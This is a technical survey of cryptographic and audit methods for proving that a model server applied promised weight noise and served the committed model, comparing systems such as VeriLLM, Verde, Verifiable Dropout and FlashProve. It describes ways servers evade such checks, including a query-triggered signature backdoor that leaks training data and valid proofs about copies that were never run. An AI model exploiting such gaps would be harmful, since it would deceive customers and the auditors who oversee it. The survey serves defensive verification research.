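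A verifier could skip this work and approve everything, since most workers are honest. VeriLLM therefore makes each verifier commit to its own activations with a Merkle tree and then open a few random positions. A program on a blockchain compares the opened values with the worker's, allowing for rounding, and takes the deposit of any verifier whose values differ too much.

In VeriLLM, the VRF's output determines which machines do which job and which activations the verifiers must open. Its proof shows that the scheduler didn't handpick them. In the running example, the VRF's output determines the noise added to the weights. Both companies could truthfully say that their service "uses a VRF", but a valid proof from VeriLLM would not show whether any noise was added to the model's weights.

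A service could use VRFs for both purposes, with different parties holding the keys. The party that picks the places to check must not reveal them to the server in advance. VeriLLM's scheduler can compute its choice of machines as soon as it has the request, so a scheduler colluding with a worker could tell the worker which verifiers to bribe.

Wang and colleagues say VeriLLM is secure if most machines in the network are honest, even when most verifiers in one small group are dishonest, because an honest worker can appeal once to a new group. They say a verifier does about 1% of the work of the original inference. That looks optimistic, since Rinberg and colleagues consider a three- to tenfold speed-up typical, which implies 10% to 33%. Every verifier also needs a copy of its part of the model, so a company that won't share its weights can't use VeriLLM.

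### One honest server out of two

Verde requires only one honest server instead of an honest majority. The client sends the same request to two or more servers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the servers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation to a referee, who can be the client. The referee finds the first operation with matching inputs and different outputs, then recomputes it to see which server is wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They designed the protocol mainly for training but say it extends directly to inference.

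Verde would handle weight noise well if the published procedure listed adding the noise as an operation. An honest server and a lazy one would start with the same base weights and seed, and their results would first differ at the first layer where the lazy server left out the noise. The referee would need only that layer's weights and noise to settle the dispute.

The servers must get bit-for-bit identical results, or honest ones would end up in disputes over rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs arithmetic in the same order on different chips. It made inference with a Llama model of about a billion weights around 60% slower on an A100 chip. Running everything on two servers also at least doubles the computation. They estimate the total at less than ten times the computation needed to run the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic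 proofs.

If every server is dishonest, the client may accept a wrong answer. For example, if the servers all skip the noise in the same way, their answers will agree and no dispute will begin. A company with private weights would have to share them with a competitor or run both servers itself, and if it runs both, there is little reason to assume that one of them is honest.

### Auditing a random share of requests

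Since even a cheap check costs something, a verifier may check only some requests. *IMMACULATE* gives an example of how many it needs. Suppose a server cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit catches a cheated request only 1% of the time. Each audit then exposes the server with probability 0.1%, and the number needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

The number depends on how often the server cheats and how good the audit is, but not on how many requests the server handles.

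| Share of requests cheated | Chance that an audit catches a cheated request | Audits needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 1% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 1% | About 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 300,000 |

The 1% in the example is deliberately low. In *IMMACULATE*'s tests, an audit caught 1.3% to 10.3% of requests that the server had run at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit, and at least 42% of those it had given to a smaller model. The detection rate for weak weight noise may be closer to the rate for reduced precision than to the rate for a smaller model, but no one has tested this. *IMMACULATE* estimates that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 would fail an audit. This figure is extrapolated from a statistical model, because none of the few thousand honest requests tested failed.

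To avoid rejecting honest servers by chance, *IMMACULATE* proposes running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting a server only after four failures in one day. The cheating server in the example then has at least a 30% chance of rejection each day, so its chance of lasting 30 days is at most 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. The calculation assumes that the server can't tell an auditor from a customer and that it cheats often to save money.

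A clean audit record therefore limits how often a server could have cheated on average, but gives little assurance about any one answer. After passing 3,000 audits in the example, the server could still have left out the noise on several percent of requests. It could also have cheated one customer every time, if that customer's requests were rare enough. *IMMACULATE* expects auditors to check fewer than one request in 100,000. With a 1% detection rate, the chance of catching any one cheated answer is less than one in 10 million.

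Fines can partly make up for the low chance of detection when the server only wants to save money. If a server saves a tenth of a cent by cheating on a request and gets caught one time in 10 million, a fine of more than $10,000 makes cheating unprofitable. But that fine wouldn't deter a server for which one altered answer is worth a million dollars.

A customer who wants a particular answer audited needs to request that audit before the server deletes its records, which *IMMACULATE* allows after a set time. Lim and Yong's protocol lets a verifier start with a few chunks and later request more under the same commitments, up to all 163. Checking every chunk would eliminate the need for random selection, but it would take about eleven hours at the pace of their 70-billion-weight run.

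## Proofs that noise was drawn and applied as claimed

A server could try to prove only the random step, meaning that it expanded the right seed into noise and combined that noise with the right numbers. Such a proof covers far less arithmetic than a proof of the whole forward pass. Researchers have built proofs of this kind for dropout, published statistics and the weights of small models.

### Verifiable Dropout

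Verifiable Dropout, by Lee and colleagues, is the published system most like the running example. It pairs a checkable seed with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. At each training step, dropout sets a random fraction p of a layer's activations to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep their average the same. A customer who pays someone else to train a model wants to know that the trainer drew each mask, which determines the activations to zero, at random and applied it.

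For each dropout layer at each step, the trainer does the following:

1. It packs the model id, step number, batch id, customer's nonce and layer id into one string and hashes it.
2. It signs the hash and hashes the signature, which gives the 32-byte seed y. (With Ed25519, a dishonest signer can still choose among many valid seeds.)
3. It hashes y together with a counter, and splits each 32-byte result into eight 32-bit numbers, one per activation.
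4. It keeps an activation if its number is at least p·2³², rounded down, and drops it otherwise.
5. It multiplies the original activations by a fixed factor such as 65,536, rounds them to integers, and applies the mask to the integers inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces a proof, called a receipt, that it executed the program correctly.
6. The virtual machine writes three things into the public part of the receipt, the journal: a hash of the mask, a hash of the output and the number of activations.

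With p = 0.2, the threshold is 858,993,459. An activation of 1.50 becomes the integer 98,304. If its random number is 3 billion, the program keeps the activation and multiplies it by 5/4, giving 122,880, which stands for 1.875. If the random number is 500 million, the output is 0.

The customer checks the signature, recomputes y, verifies the receipt and compares the journal with what the trainer recorded. The journal doesn't contain y, so the customer should also expand y and confirm the hash of the mask.

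Lee and colleagues tested grids of 8 × 16, 16 × 32 and 32 × 64 activations with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The training code and the virtual machine always produced the same mask, and they produced the same output once the rounding rules matched. Proving took seconds to minutes, depending mostly on the number of activations, and the receipts were hundreds of kilobytes in size. Generating and hashing the masks without a proof added little time, so proving accounted for nearly all the overhead.

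The largest of those grids holds 2,048 activations, half of what one main layer of Llama-2-7B produces for a single token. Weight noise needs a random number for each of the model's 7 billion weights. If 10,000 numbers take 100 seconds, roughly the scale of the largest tests, that would take more than two years on the same machine. Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random sample of layers and steps, which would help with dropout but not with a single very large noise vector.

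### A valid proof about a separate copy

The receipt covers one operation on one list of integers, and nothing links that list to the training run. The trainer's ordinary floating-point code applies dropout and passes the result to the next layer. The trainer then rounds a copy of the layer's input and gives it to the virtual machine. A dishonest trainer could use a malicious mask in the floating-point code and the correct mask in the virtual machine, and the signature, receipt and hashes would all still verify. Verification caught all three kinds of tampering that Lee and colleagues tested, but none of those tests used a different mask in the training run.

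The journal also contains no hash of the input, so the trainer could feed in activations from another batch or numbers it made up. The receipt shows only that some input would produce the recorded output under the correct mask. Apart from rounding in the last digit, any output with zeros in the dropped positions meets that condition. The customer can work out those positions without a receipt, because the proof package includes y and the expansion is public. This also means the design hides only the activations, although Lee and colleagues say it hides the masks too.

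Adding a hash of the input to the journal would help, but the trainer would still have to show that the previous layer produced that input and that the next layer used the output, which means proving those layers too. It would take less computation to commit to the whole trace and open random positions. At each dropout layer, the customer would use y to check the opened output against the opened input, without needing the virtual machine.

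*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines verifiable randomness with a proof of the training itself. A company that has agreed to remove someone's data from a model can retrain without the data but choose training batches that produce almost the same updates as before. To prevent this, *zkUnlearner* uses a VRF to pick the batches and a zero-knowledge proof to show that the company trained the committed model on the committed data. These measures fail if the remaining data includes a near-copy of what the company removed, because the copy has much the same influence in any batch. *zkUnlearner* therefore adds a separate test for such copies.

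### Noise as an alibi

Publishers of statistics face a similar problem when they use differential privacy. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) gives the example of a vote on pizza toppings. A publisher who wants pineapple to win could leave out some votes and blame the discrepancy on the noise. The publisher can't prove what happened by revealing the noise, because it has to stay secret. An ordinary VRF doesn't help, because its proof reveals the seed and therefore the noise.

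Biswas and Cormode use the number of heads in a long series of coin flips as the noise. They make each flip from one private bit and one public bit:

1. The publisher picks a private bit v for every flip, commits to it, and proves in zero knowledge that it is 0 or 1.
2. The publisher and the verifier then jointly generate a public random bit b for every flip.
3. The flip comes out as v if b is 0, and as 1 − v if b is 1.
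4. The publisher releases the true count plus the number of heads.

Suppose the true count is 2 and there are four flips.

| | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bit v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Public bit b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result (1 = heads) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are three heads, so the publisher releases 5. Readers subtract the two heads expected on average and estimate the count as 3. The flips are fair because b is fair, even if a dishonest publisher sets every v to 0. They are secret because only the publisher knows v. The publisher must choose v before seeing b, since otherwise it could choose v to get any result.

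The verifier still has to check the total without seeing the flips. Biswas and Cormode use Pedersen commitments, which have the form

Com(x, r) = gˣ·hʳ,

where g and h are public elements of a group and r is a random number that hides x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

Com(x₁, r₁) · Com(x₂, r₂) = Com(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂).

For a flip with b = 1, the verifier divides g by the commitment to v, which gives g¹⁻ᵛ·h⁻ʳ, a commitment to 1 − v. The verifier then multiplies the commitments to all the flips and all the votes together, and the publisher opens only the product. A publisher who left out a vote or changed the total could not open the product to the published number.

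The voters publish commitments to their own votes, so the publisher can't use made-up data and then prove that it added the right noise. Lee and colleagues' design lacks this safeguard because the trainer supplies both the activations and the proof.

In a test with a million voters, the whole procedure took about 19 seconds of computation on an Apple M1 computer, including 13 seconds to prove and check that the private values were bits. The amount of computation rises quickly with stronger privacy, because halving ε, the measure of permitted leakage in differential privacy, quadruples the number of flips.

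Biswas and Cormode also proved that no protocol of this kind can be secure against both a publisher and a verifier who each have unlimited computing power. Security against at least one of them must depend on a problem that is hard to solve, such as finding x from gˣ.

### Shorter seeds and cheaper noise

*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) replaces the separate private and public bits with two short seeds. The server picks a seed σ and commits to it. The verifier then sends a seed φ, and the server expands σ + φ into noise. If either party picks its seed at random, the sum is random. The server proves in zero knowledge that it expanded the sum correctly and added the noise to the committed data, so the verifier never learns the noise. A server that adds weight noise for differential privacy could use this method in place of a VRF. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*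 (2026), clients add noise to their own data, and each client likewise proves that it has made a valid commitment before it receives the server's share of the randomness.

Proof systems work most easily with addition and multiplication, so Sun and He chose an expansion built from those. The k-th random bit, counting from zero, is 1 if σ + φ + k is a perfect square modulo a large prime. Take the prime 7, whose nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4. If σ + φ = 1, the first four numbers to test are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give the bits 1, 1, 0, 1. The server proves that a bit is 1 by using the number's square root. If the bit is 0, it multiplies the number by a known non-square and uses the root of the product, because the product of two non-squares is always a square. In the example, the number 3 gives a 0, and multiplying it by the non-square 3 gives 9, which equals 2 modulo 7 and has 3 as a square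 root.

Sun and He's noise follows a discrete Laplace distribution, where the probability of a whole number r is proportional to e^(−|r|/t) and t sets the scale. To draw the noise, the server builds two random numbers bit by bit from biased coin flips and subtracts one from the other. As ε shrinks, the number of random bits grows roughly with the square of log(1/ε), while the number of coin flips in Biswas and Cormode's method grows with 1/ε². Sun and He report that proving was between 50 and about 4 million times faster than with the earlier method. The largest speed-ups rely on estimated times for the earlier method because it would have taken too long to run.

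*VDDP* also covers servers that collude. Two servers could agree to add r and −r. Each value would follow the correct distribution, but the total noise would be zero. To prevent this, the verifier sends each server an independent φ, which makes their noise independent even if they chose their seeds together.

Sun and He don't cover Gaussian noise, the kind in the running example. The usual exact methods for sampling it draw a candidate value and reject it if it fails a test, so the number of steps varies, but many proof systems need a fixed number. *PAC to the Future* (2026) uses Gaussian noise and keeps its size and shape secret. The server checks the noise's covariance matrix against a hash inside a zero-knowledge proof, then expands a seed into noise with that covariance. A company could similarly keep its noise scale s secret, but customers would then need another way to know that s wasn't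 zero.

### Adding committed noise to committed weights

The closest match to weight noise is a protocol that adds committed noise directly to committed model parameters. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, build on an earlier theorem about any procedure of the form M(W) = W + noise:

1. The server commits to W.
2. The server and the verifier generate a commitment to fresh noise, which only the server can see.
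3. Each of them combines the two commitments to get a commitment to W'.

The third step is the multiplication that Biswas and Cormode use for votes. Commitments hold integers, so write the example's weights in hundredths, as (100, −50), with noise (3, −2). For the first weight,

Com(100, r) · Com(3, u) = g¹⁰⁰⁺³·hʳ⁺ᵘ = Com(103, r + u).

The second weight becomes −52 in the same way. The verifier now holds commitments to the perturbed weights without having seen W, the noise or W'. The server doesn't need to prove the addition separately, because the verifier did it. If the server later claimed that the first perturbed weight was 100, it couldn't open the commitment to that value.

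Generating the noise takes more work. The server commits to private random bits, the verifier sends public ones, and they combine the two sets as in the coin-flip protocol. The combined bits determine a path through a public binary tree with a noise value at the end of each branch. For example, two fair bits and the end values −1, 0, 0 and 1 give noise of 0 half the time, and −1 and 1 a quarter of the time each. A deeper tree can approximate a Gaussian distribution closely. The tree's fixed depth avoids the variable number of steps that stopped Sun and He.

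Bell and colleagues apply this to training a simple classifier with differential privacy. In each of several training phases, the trainer proves that the weights are close to the best possible for that phase, then adds certified noise. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, the size of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, certification took about three hours on a laptop. They estimate that the previous method would take about 100 hours. The run needed about 12,500 noise values, each taking around 0.15 milliseconds at a standard deviation of 1, so the noise took about two seconds in total. Nearly all the remaining time went on checking the training.

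At that speed, a fresh noise value for each of 7 billion weights would take 12 days. This might be acceptable for a model that gets its noise once, before release, but not for one that gets new noise with every request. The training method also works only for convex problems, where any local optimum is the best overall, so it doesn't cover whole language models. Bell and colleagues say it could cover the last layer of a neural network. Adding the noise isn't restricted to convex problems.

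If the server may reveal the seed after answering, the client can skip the joint generation of noise. The client expands y into the noise values, raises g to each one, and multiplies the results into the server's commitments to W. Biswas and Cormode measured 35 microseconds for a full-size exponentiation. At that rate, 7 billion weights would take 68 hours. The real time should be much shorter because the noise values are small and standard methods handle many exponentiations together, but this would still be a lot of computation for one answer.

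Rounding is another problem. Adding commitments gives the exact sum of the weights and the noise, but a server that uses bfloat16 rounds that sum, which can erase weak noise that the commitment still contains. Bell and colleagues add their noise in fixed-point arithmetic, with steps of 1/256 for ordinary values, so noise of 0.03 would become 8/256, or 0.03125. A company that used bfloat16 would have to change its number format or prove that it did each rounding correctly.

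### A certified model and the model that answers

Certified addition establishes that the committed W' is the committed W plus noise from the promised distribution. Since the server commits to W before the noise exists, it can't choose a W that cancels the noise. It could still abandon the protocol for some noise values, but this changes the probability of any set of noise values by at most the probability that the verifier rejects. If the verifier rejects 1% of runs, the change is at most one percentage point.

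The lazy server can complete all these steps, produce a valid commitment to W', and then answer the request with W. As with the VRF proof, the verifier checks nothing that involves the prompt or the answer. The verifier now knows that the server computed the right perturbed weights, or at least could have, but not that it loaded them.

Bell and colleagues describe a server that exploits this gap. It holds a properly trained, differentially private model, but it checks each query for a hidden message with a valid digital signature. If it finds one, it returns the training data. Otherwise it runs the model as promised. Nobody without the signing key can produce a query that triggers the backdoor, so ordinary queries will never expose it. Bell and colleagues use this example to show that testing a model from outside can't establish differential privacy. A certificate for the weights wouldn't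 reveal the backdoor either, because the backdoor is in the code that handles queries.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers an insurance company that uses a private model to approve or deny claims. An auditor certifies the model behind a published commitment. To prevent the company from switching models afterwards, every decision must come with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's input.

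Luck and colleagues mainly warn that the certificate itself can be misleading. A company that knew the audit data in advance could train a model that scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The company followed the training procedure correctly and tampered only with the training data. Six of the nine certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. To prevent this, they propose choosing the audit data independently of the model and its training data, for example by drawing it after the company has committed to both.

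A server that randomises its weights has a different W' for every request, so a proof that refers to one fixed model isn't enough. With additive commitments, the client can multiply the published commitment to W by the commitment to that request's noise to get a commitment to W', and accept the answer only if it comes with a proof of inference for W'. The proof system would have to accept these commitments, and the server would have to prove the entire forward pass.

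## Cryptographic proofs of the whole inference

A server can prove the seed, the noise and the forward pass together, so the lazy server cannot skip any of these steps. This is the most direct way to prove that the randomness was applied to the weights. Such proofs used to take far too much computation for large language models, but the amount needed fell sharply in 2026. Nobody has published one for a model with weight noise, so the computation it would take has to be estimated from proofs of ordinary inference.

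### One statement for the seed, the noise and the answer

Suppose the VRF public key pk, the weight commitment C, the noise scale s, the expansion G, the VRF input m, the prompt x and the answer a are all public. The server proves that it knows weights W, a seed y and a VRF proof π that meet four conditions:

1. Verify(pk, m, y, π) accepts.
2. N = G(y).
3. W is the data behind the commitment C.
4. a = F(W + s·N, x, y).

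F is the whole procedure for producing an answer, including the rules for choosing tokens and for stopping. It takes y as an input because the random numbers for token sampling also come from y.

The conditions work because they share values. A server that ran W without the noise would meet the first three conditions, but it could generally meet the fourth only if N were zero, which the second condition rules out. Separate proofs of the noise and of the inference would not show that the noise was applied to the weights unless both proofs referred to the same N.

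The statement is about the answer, not what the server's chips did. In the two-weight example with greedy selection, the lazy server picks the same token as an honest one, so it could produce a valid proof later by redoing the calculation with the noise. The customer loses nothing, because the perturbed weights give the same answer. When the two answers differ, the lazy server can't produce a valid proof for its answer without breaking the cryptography.

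If the server reveals y, the VRF check can stay outside the cryptographic proof. The client can verify the VRF proof separately and then supply y as a public input when it checks the rest. If y has to stay secret, as it does when the noise provides differential privacy, the cryptographic proof must include the VRF check.

### A published relation with VRF noise in it

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) uses both arrangements in one system. It describes a blockchain whose participants, called miners, compete by answering users' prompts with a public model, instead of computing hashes that have no other use, as Bitcoin's miners do. Each answer has to depend on fresh randomness so that miners can't save effort by reusing work from an earlier prompt. For language models, the system uses the random numbers to add Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings and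 to choose the output tokens, but not to change the weights.

Each miner has one VRF key for the model's randomness and another for encryption. The protocol hashes the state of the blockchain, the user's request and the miner's identity into a base seed r. The miner evaluates the first VRF at r followed by 1, then r followed by 2, and so on, to get a list R of random numbers. It then proves, in zero knowledge, that

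- the model, run on the prompt with randomness R, gives the answer;
- the prompt matches a hash that the user published;
- the answer has the stated complexity, which sets the fee;
- the second VRF's output is correct for this request; and
- the published ciphertext is the answer, encrypted using that output.

R is public, so other participants check the first VRF's proofs themselves and use the same R when they verify the inference. The second VRF's output must stay secret because it could help outsiders recover the encrypted answer, so the inference proof includes the check of that VRF.

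The first item is the important one for the running example because it treats the model as a function of the prompt and the randomness, M(x, R), and makes no assumption about where the randomness enters. If M added noise to the weights instead of the embeddings, the relation would be very close to the joint statement above.

The seed still needs protection. In Wong and colleagues' scheme, a miner who loses the race for a block can post finished answers separately for a smaller payment, and in that case the miner chooses r. The miner could therefore try values of r until one gives a favourable answer. The client's nonce prevents this in the running example.

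The tests used GPT-2 small with prompts of 8 to 32 tokens. VRF evaluation, hashing and other bookkeeping took 0.74% of the computing time, and the inference and its proof took nearly all the rest. But a separate VRF evaluation for each random value would not scale to weight noise. Even if each 32-byte output supplied eight noise values, a model with 7 billion weights would need 875 million VRF proofs, which would take up about 71 gigabytes at 81 bytes each. Expanding the output of one VRF evaluation into all the noise values avoids this.

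### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype in which a company commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further messages from the prover. Its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token.

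Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 chip then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The client needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

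That speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 requests, with each batch taking nearly four minutes. Proving a single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. The customer would normally get the proof some time after the answer.

Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. That is a lot of computation for everyday use. However, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's rate is about 5,700 times higher, though the hardware may have differed.

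The developers also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a formal proof language. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions, and that the team doesn't promise they match. The program that produces the cryptographic proofs hasn't been formally verified. A mistake in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

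As released, FlashProve would not help a customer of the randomising server. Solberg explains that, by default, a proof covers only one token, the greedy choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule than greedy choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the server cut short still passes. The proof also refers to the fixed weights W, so an honest server would fail whenever its noise changed the greedy token, while the lazy server would pass.

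### Sable

Solberg's system, Sable, comes closer to proving the joint statement. It proves that the answer equals F(W, x, r), where r is the sampling seed, and the proof covers every generated token, including the random choices. To prove the joint statement, a designer would replace r with the VRF output and W with the perturbed weights, and add the proof that the noise came from the seed.

Sable works with remainders after division by a prime slightly below 2³¹, because small numbers make the prover fast. But two different numbers can have the same remainder, which could let a server cheat. If the prime were 7, for example, the sum 5 + 4 would leave remainder 2, and the server could pass off 2 as the correct total. In a language model, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 2²⁹. Solberg therefore proves, for every step, a bound that keeps the values in a range where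 no two numbers have the same remainder. Adding a noise term to each sum would mean working out those bounds again.

On one Blackwell-generation Nvidia chip, Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving software. FlashProve's ratio is 72 to 94, but it uses a different baseline, so the lower ratio doesn't show that Sable is faster. Solberg finds that Sable's proving time per token and per parameter in use is about the same as FlashProve's when Sable is run on ordinary models, and 6 to 11 times as long when it is run on a mixture of experts.

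Sable's proofs are also larger, at 134.8 mebibytes for the 4,096-token sequence, and they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. For now the system suits open-weight models. Customers of those models could in principle do a logit check instead, but Sable lets them check an answer in 19 seconds on one processor core, without the hardware to run a 32-billion-parameter model.

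### Integer proofs of floating-point models

FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only integers, because a proof needs a calculation with one exact result. The integer version isn't quite the same model. FlashProve's integer version picked a different greedy token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed at 13.7% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

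The difference matters little if the company serves the integer version, as Solberg intends, because the customer then gets the answer the proof covers. It is a serious problem if the company serves the floating-point version and later proves the integer one. If the two versions disagreed on 6.8% of tokens independently, they would match on every token of a 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time. A rule that allowed some mismatches would accept honest replies, but it might also accept a reply from plain W, because weak noise changes fewer tokens than the switch to integers does.

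Serving the integer version also makes the proof equally conclusive for weak and strong weight noise, provided that the conversion to integers doesn't erase that noise. The logit check needed hundreds or thousands of tokens when numerical noise hid the gap between W and the perturbed weights, but exact arithmetic has no numerical noise.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects integer versions altogether because "the surrogate is not what runs". Song, an independent researcher, adds that a company whose proofs sometimes fail would leak information, since whether a proof exists depends on hidden activations. FlashProve-Next instead checks samples of the floating-point calculation:

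1. The company publishes one commitment covering its weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling key and rounding contracts. A rounding contract sets how far the result of an operation may stray from a reference result.
2. The server answers normally and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation.
3. Afterwards it commits to the record, and a hash of that commitment selects random blocks and token choices.
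4. The server proves in zero knowledge that each selected output is within the permitted distance of a result recalculated from the recorded inputs.

Song chooses the sample size to allow for a server that keeps altering its record to get convenient blocks. If at least half of the computation is bad, each sample misses the bad part with probability at most 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the server would succeed with total probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws three groups of 105 samples, 315 in all.

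The guarantee doesn't cover a server whose bad computation stays below the threshold. At the default threshold of one half, it wouldn't rule out omitting the weight noise from just under half of the model, measured by amount of computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Missing noise would also count as bad only where it changed an output by more than the rounding contract permits. Song tested quantisation and other ways to save computation, but not missing weight noise.

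FlashProve-Next samples tokens using a committed secret key, a client nonce and a server nonce. Song says it does not prevent a provider from trying many server nonces to steer the tokens. Evaluating a VRF on the client's nonce and a counter would remove the provider's choice of nonce.

In calibration tests on five models, the rounding contracts rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results. The complete proofs cover much smaller models than those of the other two systems. For Qwen3-0.6B, a faster version with 153 samples chosen from an external seed took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song hasn't yet finished proving that this version is zero-knowledge.

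| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation proved | Integer version | Integer version, which the company also serves | Samples of the floating-point calculation |
| Model in the main timed test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Proving time | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds |
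| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Random token sampling | Not checked | Proved for every token | Checked on a sample of tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, with the security proof unfinished |

### What weight noise would add

The estimates below come from simple arithmetic on the figures above. No one has measured how much computation it takes to prove weight noise in a language model.

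Committing to new weights for each request would be hopeless at FlashProve's speed of 39 minutes per commitment. Fortunately, the server can keep one commitment to W, because

(W + s·N)·x = W·x + s·N·x.

In the two-weight example, W·x is 1.50 and s·N·x is 0.04, which add up to 1.54. The server proves the first product against its lasting commitment and the second against the seed. The identity applies to every matrix product in the model. It holds exactly for integers but not for floating-point numbers, so the server's specification has to define when rounding happens.

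Keeping the products separate also preserves weak noise. Sable's matrix products use 8-bit integers. Suppose the largest weight in a column is four standard deviations from zero and is stored as 127. One standard deviation is then about 32 steps, and noise at 1% of that size is typically a third of a step. If the server added this noise to the stored weights and rounded to the nearest step, nearly nine in ten weights would not change. In a separate product, N can have its own, finer scale.

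The second product needs as many multiplications as the first, so it roughly doubles the matrix arithmetic in the proof. It also differs for every request, so the server can't share that work across a batch. FlashProve drops from 111 tokens per second to 17 when it proves one request at a time, which suggests that sharing matters a great deal.

Tying N to the seed is harder. At 32 random bits for each of 7 billion weights, the expansion produces 28 gigabytes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives 32 bytes at a time, so the server would need

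28,000,000,000 / 32 = 875 million

hash outputs. If the seed is secret, the server has to prove all of them. Solberg built a circuit for another hash function, BLAKE3, that takes 2.8 microseconds to prove one compression, the function's basic step. At 32 bytes per compression, 875 million of them would take about 41 minutes. For a model with 32 billion weights, the time would be about 3.1 hours, compared with 92.5 seconds for Sable's proof of the entire inference. For Maverick, with 400 billion weights, it would be 39 hours if the request used every expert.

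A designer could reduce this by using 16 random bits per weight, which would halve the number of hashes, and by taking 64 bytes from each BLAKE3 compression, which might halve it again. Turning the random bits into Gaussian values needs roughly one table lookup per weight. For a 32-billion-weight model, that adds about 32 billion lookups, which is small compared with the roughly 700 billion already in Sable's 16,384-token proof. Even with both savings, proving the hashes for that model would take about 47 minutes.

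If the server can reveal the seed after answering, the client can do the expansion instead, and the server no longer has to prove any hashes. In a proof system like Sable's, checking the product N·x reduces to checking one sum of N's entries, weighted by random numbers that the server couldn't predict. A client who knows y can generate the entries and compute that sum. The expansion takes 875 million hashes, or about 90 seconds at 10 million hashes per second. This is several times longer than checking a FlashProve proof, but an ordinary computer can manage it. The base weights stay hidden because N doesn't depend on them. Every client who checks an answer would have to repeat the expansion.

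### Noise with fewer random numbers

The server could also use noise that needs less randomness. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, independent noise takes 16.8 million random numbers. Rank-one noise takes two random vectors u and v of 4,096 numbers each and sets every entry of N to the product of an entry of u and an entry of v. That needs only 8,192 random numbers. It also makes the extra product easy to compute, because

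N·x = u·(v·x).

With u = (1, −1), v = (0.02, 0.01) and x = (2, 1), for example, v·x is 0.05 and N·x is (0.05, −0.05).

A 7-billion-weight model has as many weights as about 417 matrices of that size, so it would need about 3.4 million random numbers. The expansion shrinks from 28 gigabytes to 14 megabytes, and proving its hashes would take just over a second at Solberg's rate. Noise in the embeddings, as in Wong and colleagues' design, would take similarly little computation to prove, because a 1,000-token prompt with embeddings of 4,096 numbers needs 4.1 million random values.

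However, rank-one noise may not do what the company promised. It shifts each matrix's output only in the direction u or its opposite, whereas independent noise disturbs each component of that output separately. No published test shows how well rank-one noise would protect a language model against adversarial inputs.

For differential privacy it clearly fails as a replacement for Gaussian noise on the weights. Suppose that training with and without one person's record gives base matrices W₁ and W₂. Differential privacy needs the noise to make the two cases hard to tell apart, so the same perturbed matrix must be able to come from either. With rank-one noise, this would require

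W₁ + N₁ = W₂ + N₂, and therefore W₁ − W₂ = N₂ − N₁.

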